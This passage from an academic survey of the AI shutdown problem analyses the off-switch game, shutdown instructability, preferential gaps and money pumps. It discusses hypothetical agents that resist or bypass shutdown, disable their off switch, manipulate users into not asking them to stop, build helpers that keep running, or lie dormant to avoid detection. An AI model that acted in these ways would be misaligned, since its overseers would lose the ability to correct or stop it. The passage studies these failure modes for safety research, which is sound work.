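To defer, the agent must also be unsure enough about its action, given how often the human makes mistakes. An agent that is certain its action is good has nothing to learn from her, and if she might wrongly stop it, it will act at once. Sometimes we would want this, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't just make an agent as unsure as possible, because that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out the trade-off for an agent whose beliefs follow a normal distribution.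 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

### Whether the agent expects to obey

In the game, the human's decision switches the agent off directly, so shutdown is imposed. Suppose instead that she can only tell the agent to stop, and it has to carry out the order itself. Let *r* be the probability that the agent gives to obeying. If she tells it to stop, it gets 0 if it obeys and −20 if it doesn't, so waiting is worth

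6 − 8(1 − *r*).

If *r* is below 0.25, this is below 0 and the agent prefers to switch itself off. If *r* is 0, waiting is worth −2, the same as acting at once, because the agent will ignore the human's answer.

An agent that wants what is best for the human and trusts her judgment will obey her as long as its preferences stay the same. In that case, all three kinds of planner set *r* at 1. But suppose the agent will become attached to the action while preparing it, and its new preferences would lead it to obey only one order in ten.

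| Planner | *r* | Value it gives to waiting | What it does | Real expected value, by its original preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 6 | Waits, but usually ignores an order to stop | −1.2 |
| Sophisticated | 0.1 | −1.2 | Switches itself off | 0 |
| Resolute | 1 | 6 | Waits and obeys | 6 |

The sophisticated agent does no harm but also does no work. It would give up as much as 6 for an off switch that the human controls directly, because that would let it wait safely.

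A low *r* can lead an agent to bypass the human instead of switching itself off. If a bad action were worth −10 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth 2 and waiting would be worth 2 + 4*r*. If delay reduced the value of waiting by 1, an agent with *r* below 0.25 would act without asking, because it wouldn't trust itself to obey.

These results are inferences from the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to later work, but they warn that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, find out for itself whether the action is good, and then decide.

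### Two decisions and three conditions

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a causal model that separates the agent's influence on the human from its response to her. The agent's first decision affects the human, who may then request shutdown. Its second decision is whether to obey. The first decision may also affect whether the system really shuts down, for example if the agent has built helpers that keep running. In their example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking could steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask to stop, or open a new chat window when she does.

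They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests shutdown, the agent and its helpers are certain to shut down. This includes requests that she would not normally make.
- **Vigilance.** The agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she can expect to be better off with the agent shut down.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down does not leave the human below a neutral level of expected utility. This rules out an agent that protects itself by becoming indispensable.

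Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions has an expected value of at least 0 for the human.

Obedience is the condition that directly concerns the second decision, while caution mostly concerns what the agent does beforehand. Carey and Everitt judge vigilance by the agent's actual policy, including its future choices, although vigilance seems to belong to the first decision, when the agent could deceive the human. Suppose a naive agent tells its operator that it will stop an experiment before the dangerous stage, so she lets it continue. If it will in fact carry on, she has failed to request a shutdown she needed, and the agent has not ensured vigilance, even though it reported its plan sincerely.

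The planning model also affects what their proofs about algorithms guarantee. The algorithms choose the rules for both decisions together, as one policy, and the proofs are about that policy. A resolute agent would carry it out, but a naive agent might choose the same policy and then abandon the rule for the second decision. The proofs therefore apply to an agent that chooses again at that point only if it still prefers to obey when a request comes.

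Jessica Taylor proposed one of these algorithms, causal indifference, in 2016. It deals with the heavy machinery that the compensated agent neglected. The agent adds its score for working if no request comes to its score for shutting down if one does, ignoring its own influence on whether a request comes. Software that halts the machinery on request scores 9.99 + 0, and software that doesn't scores 10 − 1,000, so the agent writes the software that does. However, the agent still has no incentive to keep the human properly informed.

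Obedience can matter even if an agent already knows when to shut down. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates the user into requesting the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she requests. It shuts down exactly when she would want it to, but it would fail her if she simply wanted it to obey her. They prove that an obedient agent that ensures vigilance never leaves the human worse off in expectation than shutdown would, even if her wishes change, provided the change doesn't make her less vigilant. An agent that acts only on its knowledge of her present wishes lacks this guarantee.

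### When the human may be wrong

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why an agent in the off-switch game might not defer, one of which is that the human's answer may be misleading. The agent may mishear her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Asking gains Rob very little because he is already confident that the booking is good, so booking without asking is better if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. The agent with the +10 and −20 action is much less sure, so it can tolerate more error. If the human is wrong with probability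 *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e* to it, which is above 0 if she is wrong less than about 43 per cent of the time.

Neth also points out that deferring differs from learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then choose freely, asking would never make him worse off. But with an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel even if she said no, because the booking would still be worth about 2.8 to her on average. His *r* is therefore 0, although his preferences haven't changed. Making Rob resolute wouldn't help, because obeying her isn't part of his best plan.

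The off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. Neth objects that if people can send misleading signals, designers have to get the agent's initial beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. This seems right as a criticism of the claim that such agents will *always* defer, though agents that are unsure enough still have a reason to defer.

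### Refusing free information

Neth's other reason is that an agent may not value learning at all. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that advanced agents will probably have some doubt about this, because exact updating is computationally intractable and physical systems can fail. Any such doubt, however small, makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will choose the best option after learning, so the theorem may not apply to an agent with *r* below 1.

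The theorem can also fail for agents that violate independence, the condition that an outcome two gambles share shouldn't affect which gamble the agent prefers. Neth's example is Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, which lets agents give special weight to the worst outcomes. Such agents may avoid information because it could mislead them.

Suppose an agent scores a gamble by starting with the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of its probability. Its action has a 0.75 probability of being good. A good action is worth 20 to the human, a bad one is worth −10, and switching off is worth 0. The human is too cautious. She approves the action half the time, always correctly. The other half of the time she tells the agent to stop, and half of these refusals are mistakes.

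- Acting without asking: −10 + 0.75² × 30 ≈ 6.9
- Asking and obeying: 0 + 0.5² × 20 = 5
- Acting after a refusal: −10 + 0.5² × 30 = −2.5, compared with 0 for stopping

A sophisticated agent foresees that it would obey the human's refusal, so it values asking at 5 and forgoes free information by acting without asking.

A naive agent rates asking the human and then acting regardless of the answer as highly as acting at once. If it has even a slight reason to ask, it asks, and if the human refuses, it changes its mind. A resolute agent with the same plan acts despite the refusal. Only the naive agent lets the human stop it, as in the case where pressing the button replaced the agent's goal.

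The preferences in the example violate independence. Obeying and ignoring the human have the same result if she approves, so an agent that satisfied independence would rank the two plans the same way before and after a refusal. With these numbers, an expected-utility agent would ignore a refusal because acting would still be worth 5 on average, but it would have no reason to avoid hearing one.

A direct off switch would have helped the sophisticated agent that expected to disobey, but it doesn't help here because this agent already expects to obey. Its operators would have to stop it from acting before it asks. They could also avoid building agents with such preferences, but Neth notes that many people are sensitive to risk and may want artificial agents to be so too.

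### A request to stop as evidence

Thorstad is more optimistic about deference. He argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. An agent that prefers to keep running may prefer to shut down once a human has asked it to, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when he asks.

Thorstad modifies the shutdown-influencing state so that a human may request shutdown before the agent chooses between Prevent, Leave and Cause. A request is evidence that carrying on could lead to disaster. Because a disaster would be so bad, even a moderate increase in its probability can make the agent want to shut down.

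For example, suppose carrying on is worth 10, except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Before any request, its expected value is 8.99. If operators request shutdown in 90 per cent of the cases heading for disaster and 1 per cent of the others, a request raises the probability of disaster to about 8 per cent. Carrying on is then worth about −73, so the agent would rather shut down. It has this reason when it has to obey, so *r* is 1 without any commitment or binding device.

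But suppose the operators also shut the agent down in half of the harmless cases, for maintenance or drills. A request is then only weak evidence of danger, and carrying on is still worth about 8, so the agent prefers to keep running. An agent that obeys only because requests are evidence will therefore resist routine ones. This violates clause 1 of Thornley's shutdown problem, but it matters less for Thorstad's version, which only concerns shutdown when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad suggests that his argument is stronger if operators can also explain how worried they are.

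The argument also requires the agent to care about the disasters that its operators fear. If an agent cares only about discovering facts, a request may show that people object to its work, but not that it will discover fewer facts by continuing. Thorstad replies that anyone who expects agents to be this unconcerned about people has to argue for it. He adds that an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between heeding a request and resisting it. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem doesn't apply to it.

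### Ranking obedience above every task

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose an agent that obeys a shutdown order whether or not the order is evidence of danger. They also want to change how agents learn people's preferences.

Developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose between a kind but vague answer and a clear but hurtful one might choose differently on different days. The system would then treat her as prone to error, and if it was certain about her preferences, it would never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting people report that options are incomparable, and representing their preferences with several utility functions rather than one. They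 prove that, under this approach, no other option is better than deferring if the human is rational. However, acting and deferring may themselves be incomparable, so the result doesn't ensure that the agent defers. Its choice in that case depends on how it handles preferential gaps.

For shutdown itself, they consider an agent that learns whether the human wants it off and then decides whether to comply. They require that it never block a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't, and that its preferences about shutdown be independent of its preferences about its tasks. They show that the agent can meet these requirements if it gets a bonus, added to its task score, for following her instruction to shut down or keep running.

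No size of bonus for complying works well. If the bonus is 100, the agent ignores an order when doing so lets it complete eleven more tasks worth 10 each. If the bonus is infinite, every option in which the agent complies scores infinity, so the agent can't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent first compares whether its options comply with the instruction, and uses its task scores only to break ties. This is a "non-Archimedean" utility, in which no number of small gains can add up to a large one.

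If these preferences stay the same, a naive, a sophisticated and a resolute agent will all obey and expect to obey. But the preferences cause problems when the agent is uncertain about outcomes. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that giving "do not kill" this kind of priority might prevent an agent from ever driving a car, because any journey could cause a death. They think shutdown is easier, because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences. But a real agent could rarely be certain that it would shut down properly. If it ranked options first by the probability of complying, it would choose a much worse way of doing its job to reduce the risk of a failed shutdown by one in a billion.

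The ranking also covers only the second decision in Carey and Everitt's model. Benavoli and colleagues' agent receives its instruction before it acts, so it can't influence what the human wants. An agent that could influence her would comply equally well by shutting down when she told it to and by carrying on when she didn't. Its task scores would then break the tie, and if it could score higher by carrying on, it would try to talk her out of shutting it down.

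## Incomplete preferences and the risk of dominated plans

Thornley's First Theorem shows that an agent leaves its shutdown button alone only if it has no preference between what it expects if the button is pressed and what it expects if it isn't. His Second Theorem suggests that useful agents with complete preferences will rarely lack such a preference, so he proposes agents with preferential gaps. Critics reply that these agents will follow dominated plans, ending up worse off by their own standards than they could have been, but whether this happens depends on how the agents plan.

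### The Second Theorem

The theorem assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. If an agent that meets these conditions has no preference between X and Y, then for any option Z, it prefers Z to X exactly when it prefers Z to Y, and it prefers X to Z exactly when it prefers Y to Z. This is because Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y, and Transitivity then extends every preference about one to the other.

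Thornley applies this to an agent that discovers facts. The agent may run for a short or a long time and find from 0 to 5 facts, so there are six short trajectories and six long ones. Pairing each short trajectory with each long one gives 36 pairs. Among trajectories of the same length, the agent prefers those with more facts.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2. It prefers a long run with 3 facts to a long run with 2, so it must also prefer the long run with 3 to the short run with 3. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, which means the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the remaining pairs, at least 30, it has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the First Theorem it will act on that preference if it can influence the button.

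The share of ties shrinks as the agent becomes more discriminating. If it could find anywhere from 0 to 100 facts, there would be 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, just under 1 per cent. Thornley grants that a useful agent need not have such exact preferences. It only has to generally prefer more facts, but even then it will have many preferences between runs of different lengths.

A designer could make the agent less discriminating, but that would also make it less useful. Armstrong's compensation term also avoids the problem, by violating Option Set Independence, but it has the faults that Soares and colleagues found. The remaining option is to give up Completeness. An agent with preferential gaps can follow the pattern that POST describes, lacking a preference in all 36 pairs while still preferring more facts to fewer within each length. It has no preference between a short run with 3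 facts and a long run with 2, and still has none when the long run improves to 3.

### A money pump for agents with gaps

Suppose such an agent is choosing its work for the day. The first job on offer, A, runs until evening and yields 5 facts. If the agent turns A down, it can choose between A−, which also runs until evening but yields only 4 facts, and B, which ends at noon and yields 3. The agent prefers A to A− and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

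If the agent turns down A and then takes A−, it loses a fact and gains nothing in return. Decision theorists call this tree the single-souring money pump, because A− is a slightly worse, or "soured", version of A. The agent knows in advance which decisions it will face, as Gustafsson requires of a money-pump argument.

A myopic agent treats the first decision as a swap of A for B and the second as a swap of B for A−. It has no preference between the two options in either swap, so it may make both.

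A naive agent compares three plans and rules out A−, because A is better. It may plan on B and turn down A. At the second choice point, A is no longer available, so the agent chooses afresh between A− and B, and it doesn't prefer B to A−. If it tosses a coin whenever its preferences leave a choice open, it will end up with A− one time in four.

A sophisticated agent has to predict its own choice between A− and B. If it knows it would take A−, it compares A− with A and takes A. If it knows it would take B, it may choose either A or B. In both cases it avoids A−. But it may know only that it is equally likely to take either. It then compares A with a gamble that gives A− or B with equal probability. If its preferential gap is wide enough, it has no preference between A and the gamble, so it may turn A down and end up with A−.

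A resolute agent picks A or B at the start and carries out its choice. It never ends up with A−, because it would never have planned to.

The myopic and naive agents can avoid the loss. Unlike an agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, they are not forced into it by any step of the pump. But an agent that loses facts at random is bad at finding facts, so its developers, or the agent itself, might want to remove the gaps in its preferences that allow this.

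A sophisticated agent can follow a dominated plan even if it predicts its choices exactly. Thornley notes that it does well in the single-souring pump but not in another tree in Gustafsson's book. An invented tree shows how this can happen. The agent first turns left or right. On the left it can have A− or B, and on the right A or B−, where B− is a slightly worse version of B. Suppose it would take A− on the left and B− on the right. Its preferences permit both choices, and it predicts both correctly. At the start, it therefore sees a choice between A− and B−, and whichever it picks, it could have had something it prefers by going the other way.

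Thornley concludes that agents with incomplete preferences must be resolute to avoid money pumps, but he doesn't think these pumps prove that capable agents will have complete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions, and that one assumption behind the argument for Completeness is probably false.

### Petersen's choice rule

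*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* aims to show that naive and sophisticated agents can escape the pumps too, if they use the right rule for choosing among plans. The rule builds on one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls Strong Maximality. An agent applies it by elimination:

1. Strike out every option to which it prefers another available option.
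2. Strike out every remaining option that it considers exactly as good as one it has struck out.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing more goes.

One rule for choosing with incomplete preferences has two steps. The agent first strikes out every option it ranks below another, and then every option it ranks equal to one already struck out. It may choose any option that is left. The second step matters only if the agent's preferences are not transitive. Bradley gives the example of a teacher who knows her students' marks only within a range. She ranks Ann above Bob because Ann is clearly better at maths and their ranges for English overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol equal because each is clearly better at one subject. She doesn't rank Ann and Carol against each other because their ranges overlap in both subjects. If she has one prize to give, she strikes out Bob because he ranks below Ann,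 and then Carol because she ranks equal to Bob, which leaves only Ann. Without the second step, she could also give the prize to Carol.

If the teacher's ranking were transitive, she would have to put Ann above Carol, and the two rules would agree. Petersen doesn't require transitivity, only Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of options in which each is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. The teacher's ranking meets this condition.

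Strong Maximality alone doesn't save the naive agent in the job example, because A− and B both survive elimination once A has gone. Petersen therefore adds a condition about the past. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent may follow a plan if

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- (b) no other plan that meets (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

For (b) to rule out A−, calling one plan "more choiceworthy" than another has to mean that the agent was earlier permitted to choose the first but not the second. The agent never preferred B to A−, so comparing them directly would rule out neither. But at the start, the agent was permitted to plan on B and not on A−, because A was better than A−. So at the second choice point, (b) rules out A−, and the agent takes B.

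On this reading, the rule always permits at least one option. If the agent mistakenly misses both A and B and must then choose between A− and B−, it may take either, because neither plan was permissible before.

### The six propositions

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no sequence of choices can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also avoids losses that its preferences merely permit. He notes in footnotes that any opportunistic agent is also unexploitable. He gives six propositions about when agents with gaps in their preferences have these properties.

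| Proposition | Planner | Rule and conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic | Strong Maximality, no uncertainty | No pump can force it into a loss |
| 2 | Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality, no uncertainty | It ends up with a strongly maximal outcome |
| 3 | Naive | Dynamic Strong Maximality, stable preferences, plan-independent probabilities | Its earlier and later judgements of plans agree |
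| 4 | Sophisticated | Strong Maximality only | It may miss the strongly maximal outcomes |
| 5 | Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality, no uncertainty | It ends up with a strongly maximal outcome |
| 6 | Sophisticated | Dynamic Strong Maximality, stable preferences | Its earlier and later judgements of plans agree |

Proposition 1 holds even if the agent has no foresight. To force a loss, a money pump has to lead the agent through a series of swaps, each of which it strictly prefers to make, and leave it with something worse than it started with. The agent's preferences would then form a cycle containing a strict preference, which Suzumura consistency forbids. The proposition doesn't cover the job example, where the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't require it.

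Proposition 2 does cover a naive agent that uses the full rule. The agent can reconsider the tree at every step and will still reach one of the outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. If it accepts a plan now, it will accept the rest of that plan later, and it won't later accept anything it would have rejected earlier.

Proposition 3 extends this to chance events under further assumptions. The agent values a plan at the probability-weighted average value of what it prescribes after each possible event. If representing the agent's preferences takes several utility functions, it calculates an average for each and has a preference between plans only where the averages agree. Its preferences must not change over time, and the probability of an event must not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

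This last condition ensures that a better choice after an event also makes for a better plan before it. Whether or not the agent's preferences have gaps, the condition fails in the earlier case where operators foresee which job the agent will take.

### Where ordinary sophisticated choice fails

A sophisticated agent's backward reasoning has no defined result at a choice point where no option is best. Petersen adopts a remedy that the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. When several options are permissible, the agent splits the problem into parts, assumes it will choose a different option in each part, solves every part and picks the solution it likes best.

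Splitting is enough for the job example. If the agent assumes it would take A−, the solution is A. If it assumes it would take B, the solution is A or B. It therefore picks A or B. In the tree with a left and a right branch, A and B are also the best solutions. The agent then follows its plan unless it has what Rabinowicz calls "a positive reason for deviation". It will turn left for B and then take B, although it has no preference between B and A−.

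Proposition 4 shows that splitting combined with Strong Maximality can still fail, because an agent working backwards compares only a few options at a time. For example, Bradley's teacher might award her prize in two stages, first choosing whether to give it to Carol at once or hold a final between Ann and Bob. Working backwards, she sees that Ann would win the final, so she drops Bob. She doesn't rank Ann and Carol against each other, so she may then give the prize to Carol. If she had compared all three together, she would have ruled out both Bob and Carol.

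Strong Maximality violates a condition called Set Expansion. If two options are both permissible in a set, and one of them is still permissible after the set grows, Set Expansion requires that the other still be permissible too. Ann and Carol are both permissible when they are the only options, but adding Bob makes Carol impermissible while Ann remains permissible.

This failure seems less serious for Thornley's purposes than it may sound. The teacher doesn't rank anyone above Carol, so giving Carol the prize isn't a dominated plan in the ordinary sense. The example also requires intransitive preferences, whereas Thornley wants agents that violate only one standard axiom, Completeness. If preferences are transitive and nothing is uncertain, splitting alone leads to an undominated outcome, because such an outcome survives every comparison as the agent reasons back through the tree, and the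 agent can then use it to eliminate the dominated ones.

Replacing Strong Maximality with Dynamic Strong Maximality restores the guarantee even for preferences like the teacher's (Proposition 5). Proposition 6 extends the guarantee to uncertainty, without requiring probabilities to be independent of the agent's plans. It even covers a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor puts money in front of the agent only if it foresees what the agent will do on seeing the money.

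Sophistication's apparent advantage over naivety here is limited, because Proposition 6 is only about consistency among plans that the agent would carry out. In the deployment example, the sophisticated agent that stayed out of use was consistent, since it never made a plan that it would abandon. It passed up the plan worth 6 because it couldn't rely on itself to follow that plan.

Petersen finds the resolute case easiest and omits the formal derivations. A resolute agent carries out a plan that was undominated when every alternative was still open, so gaps in its preferences don't put it at a disadvantage to an agent with complete preferences.

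### Is the rule resoluteness under another name?

Dynamic Strong Maximality seems to share a feature of resolute choice, in that options the agent no longer has can affect what it chooses. At the second choice point in the job example, the agent refuses A− because it could have chosen A earlier. An agent with the same preferences that had only A− and B to choose from at the start could take either.

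Gustafsson's case for complete preferences relies on the principle that only the parts of the decision tree an agent can still reach matter to its choice. This rules out choosing in light of options the agent has already turned down. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* quotes the principle under the name Decision-Tree Separability and objects that it amounts to assuming an agent without a memory.

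A pair of decision trees shows why a naive agent with gaps in its preferences needs a rule that takes its past choices into account. Suppose the agent has to choose between A− and B−. To avoid a dominated plan, it must take B− if it has just turned down A, and A− if it has just turned down B. Its remaining options are the same in both cases, so a rule that considers only those options can't choose correctly in both. The agent could avoid the problem by always breaking ties in the same way, for example by treating every noon job as worth two facts more than it yields. But it would then act as if its preferences were complete, and would again have a reason to influence its shutdown button.

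The rule requires less than resoluteness in two other respects. First, condition (a) always applies, so the agent never chooses against its present preferences. Suppose that after turning down A, the agent unexpectedly comes to prefer A− to B. A resolute agent that planned on B would still take B, but an agent using Petersen's rule would take A−. For the same reason, the rule would let the agent in the deployment example disable its button once it was at work.

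Second, the rule doesn't require the agent to stick to its plan. Suppose the second choice point also offers a third job, C, and the agent has a gap between C and each of the others. The rule allows it to turn down A intending to take B, and then take C instead. A resolute agent would stay with B. An agent following the rule has to remember which options it had earlier, but not what it planned.

Thornley's claim that agents with preferential gaps must be resolute is therefore too strong if "resolute" means willing to act against a present preference. The claim is closer to the truth if "resolute" means letting unavailable options affect the choice. Thornley's own suggestion, that such agents never settle on something they like less than an option they turned down earlier, is resolute in the second sense. Gustafsson would presumably object to this too, since his principle rules out both kinds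 of resoluteness. But his more intuitive complaint, that a resolute agent does what it would rather not do, does not apply to an agent with no preference between its available options.

### An incentive to fill the gaps

In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences can do better by its own standards if it gets rid of them. In their example, the two of them have to share a pizza. John scores mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1. David scores them at 1, 2 and 3. They swap one pizza for another only if both gain, so each has a veto. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom and have a gap between anchovy and each of the other two, as the fact-finding agent has between B and its two evening jobs.

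Suppose John and David share a pizza, and either can veto a swap. On half of all evenings (the frequencies are invented), they have mushroom and are offered anchovy, which John vetoes. On the other half, they have anchovy and are offered pepperoni, which David vetoes. John's average utility is then 1.5 and David's is 2. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5, because they eat anchovy as often as before but have pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

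This doesn't work with every set of frequencies. If the offer of pepperoni comes on three evenings out of four, accepting both swaps lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve the problem with a lottery in which the pair accept pepperoni only one time in three. They then eat anchovy as often as before, and David's average rises from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5. Wentworth and Lorell argue that wherever preferences have this structure, some choice of probabilities will make a better outcome more likely and a worse one less likely, without changing how likely the third is. An agent with gaps in its preferences would therefore commit itself to more complete preferences, until it maximised a utility function. If so, designers working on the shutdown problem can't rely on the gaps to last.

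Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and note that, oddly, the two parties to the agreement think ahead when they sign it but not when they trade. Thornley builds on this point, arguing that an agent that thinks ahead can take later trades into account without any agreement, while one that doesn't will never notice what it has missed and so is under no pressure to change.

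But Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, or the training process, could shape a myopic agent's preferences in advance so that it misses fewer improvements. Thornley replies that this would not always help. Suppose that in half of cases the agent misses an improved version of A if it chooses A, and in the other half it misses an improved version of B if it chooses B. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of missing an improvement is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ whatever *p* is. Giving the agent a preference between A and B lowers this chance only if one kind of opportunity is more common than the other, as will often be true in a varied environment.

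Wentworth also doubts that we can learn much from small decision trees about a world full of possible trades. Petersen answers that his results hold for trees of any size, as long as the tree faithfully represents the agent's beliefs about what it faces.

### Keeping to a plan under uncertainty

We can test this answer with the pizza example by treating the pair as one agent with two utility functions and again assuming that both kinds of evening are equally likely. Before learning which kind it faces, the agent has four plans.

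| Plan | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Swap only for anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Swap only for pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Make both swaps | 2 | 2.5 |

Making both swaps is better than refusing both according to each utility function, so the agent rules out refusing both and may adopt any of the other three plans. So far, it doesn't need an agreement to fill the gaps in its preferences.

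Then it learns that it has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy. It has no preference between the two, and keeping the mushroom pizza is part of the permissible plan to swap only for pepperoni. On the other kind of evening, when it can swap an anchovy pizza for pepperoni, keeping the anchovy is part of the permissible plan to swap only for anchovy. If the agent is naive and keeps what it has whenever its preferences leave the choice open, it will refuse whichever swap it is offered. It will then be following the one plan it had ruled out, which was never to swap. Petersen's rule doesn't seem to prevent this, because each refusal is acceptable by itself.

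This is an inference from the example, not a published result, but it suggests that Proposition 3 guarantees less than it appears to. The agent's later choice agrees with some plan it accepted earlier, but not necessarily with one it is following. A resolute agent avoids the problem by adopting one of the three good plans and keeping to it on either kind of evening, which never requires it to act against a preference. A sophisticated agent also avoids the problem if, as in Rabinowicz's procedure, it keeps to its plan unless it has a reason not to.

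The incentive that Wentworth and Lorell describe therefore depends on how the agent plans. A naive agent would gain from an agreement to make both swaps but, as with other binding devices, would not give up anything to get one. A sophisticated agent that knew it would refuse every swap would want the agreement, and an agent that could rewrite its own preferences might fill the gaps in them for the same reason. An agent that keeps to its plans has nothing to gain from filling those gaps.

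## Whether following a plan removes the agent's neutrality about shutdown

An agent that keeps to its plans can have gaps in its preferences without following dominated plans. But once it has settled on an option, it works towards that option and passes up others, much as if it preferred the one it chose. If its plan includes when it will shut down, the gaps may no longer keep it from interfering with the shutdown button.

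*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* discusses a general form of this worry, called trammelling. Over enough choices, an agent with preferential gaps might come to act as if it had none.

### Settling everything at the start

Petersen argues that his choice rule, which stops an agent from taking options worse than ones it has turned down, does not trammel an agent that knows which decisions it faces. He relies on Bradley's distinction between the options an agent's preferences permit, the options they require and the option the agent takes. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it still doesn't prefer hay to water and could have gone either way at the start.

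Wentworth objected, in the discussion below Petersen's article, that the agent's behaviour is what matters for shutdown, regardless of what was permissible at the outset. As he reads the rule, the agent somehow picks a plan when it is switched on, and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that favour this plan. The rule would then make all the trammelling happen in the first moment instead of preventing it. Suppose one permissible plan ends with the button pressed and another with it unpressed. The agent would pick one and then make sure it happened, even if its operators wanted the other.

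Petersen replies that a single choice doesn't reveal a preference. Suppose the fact-finding agent can take an evening job that yields 5 facts, an evening job that yields 4 or a noon job that yields 3, and it takes the noon job. If it had to choose again, it might take the job that yields 5. We can't treat it as indifferent between the 5-fact evening job and the 3-fact noon job either. If it were indifferent, it would always choose a noon job that yielded 4 facts over both of them, and it might not.

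Petersen also explains that if several plans are permissible at the outset, the agent doesn't mind which of them it gets, so it has no reason to tamper with its button to change the odds between them. He grants that this isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable, and leaves the rest to Thornley's further conditions.

The first reply is correct, but Wentworth is asking about an agent that is partway through a plan, which is the kind operators usually deal with. The second reply comes closer to his question. In the discussion, Wentworth proposes a test that both replies must meet: the agent should never spend resources to change whether the button is pressed, but should still spend them to get better outcomes within each case.

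Another commenter gives an example in which this seems to fail. An agent can take A, or take B and later trade it for A+. It prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. If it considers the whole decision tree, it will not take A, because it can get A+ by taking B first. The commenter illustrates this with an agent that arranges to start up again later in better conditions, then stays inactive for a while to avoid detection. Petersen answers that the agent may end up with either B or A+ and has no reason to make one more likely than the other. That is true of the final outcome, but the agent's first choice is already settled. It reliably chooses B over A despite having no preference between them, so if B involves a press of the button, it will act to bring about a press.

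### Options that the agent did not foresee

An agent can't have judged a plan permissible at the outset if it hadn't thought of that plan. Petersen therefore proves limits on trammelling for agents that discover new choices as they go. If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, there is no trammelling.

Discovering a new option can restrict what the agent may choose. Suppose the agent chooses a noon job over an evening job that yields 5 facts, believing the choice is final, and then discovers that it could still switch to an evening job that yields 4. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids the agent to take something when it knew it could have had something better. The agent must therefore keep the noon job, even though it has no preference between that job and the new one.

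Petersen states the limit by sorting outcomes into classes. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class and no two from different classes. However many choices it faces, it can still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. These are, roughly, the best outcomes in each class. If an agent has a gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, each length is a class. With ten possible shutdown times, the agent could still choose freely among at least ten trajectories, one for each time.

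The proof assumes that the decision tree contains no chance events, which makes it less useful for shutdown. A real agent can usually change only how likely it is to shut down at each time. If all its options give some probability to every shutdown time and it can compare them all, the options form a single class and the limit guarantees just one option. Whether the agent interferes with its button then depends on how it ranks lotteries.

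### POST and Timestep Dominance

Under POST, the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between any two trajectories of different lengths, where length is the time until shutdown. In this work, Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

POST covers only choices between certain outcomes, so Thornley at first added a second principle for lotteries, called Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected total utility is at least as high for every possible shutdown time and higher for at least one. The principle requires the agent to prefer the dominating lottery.

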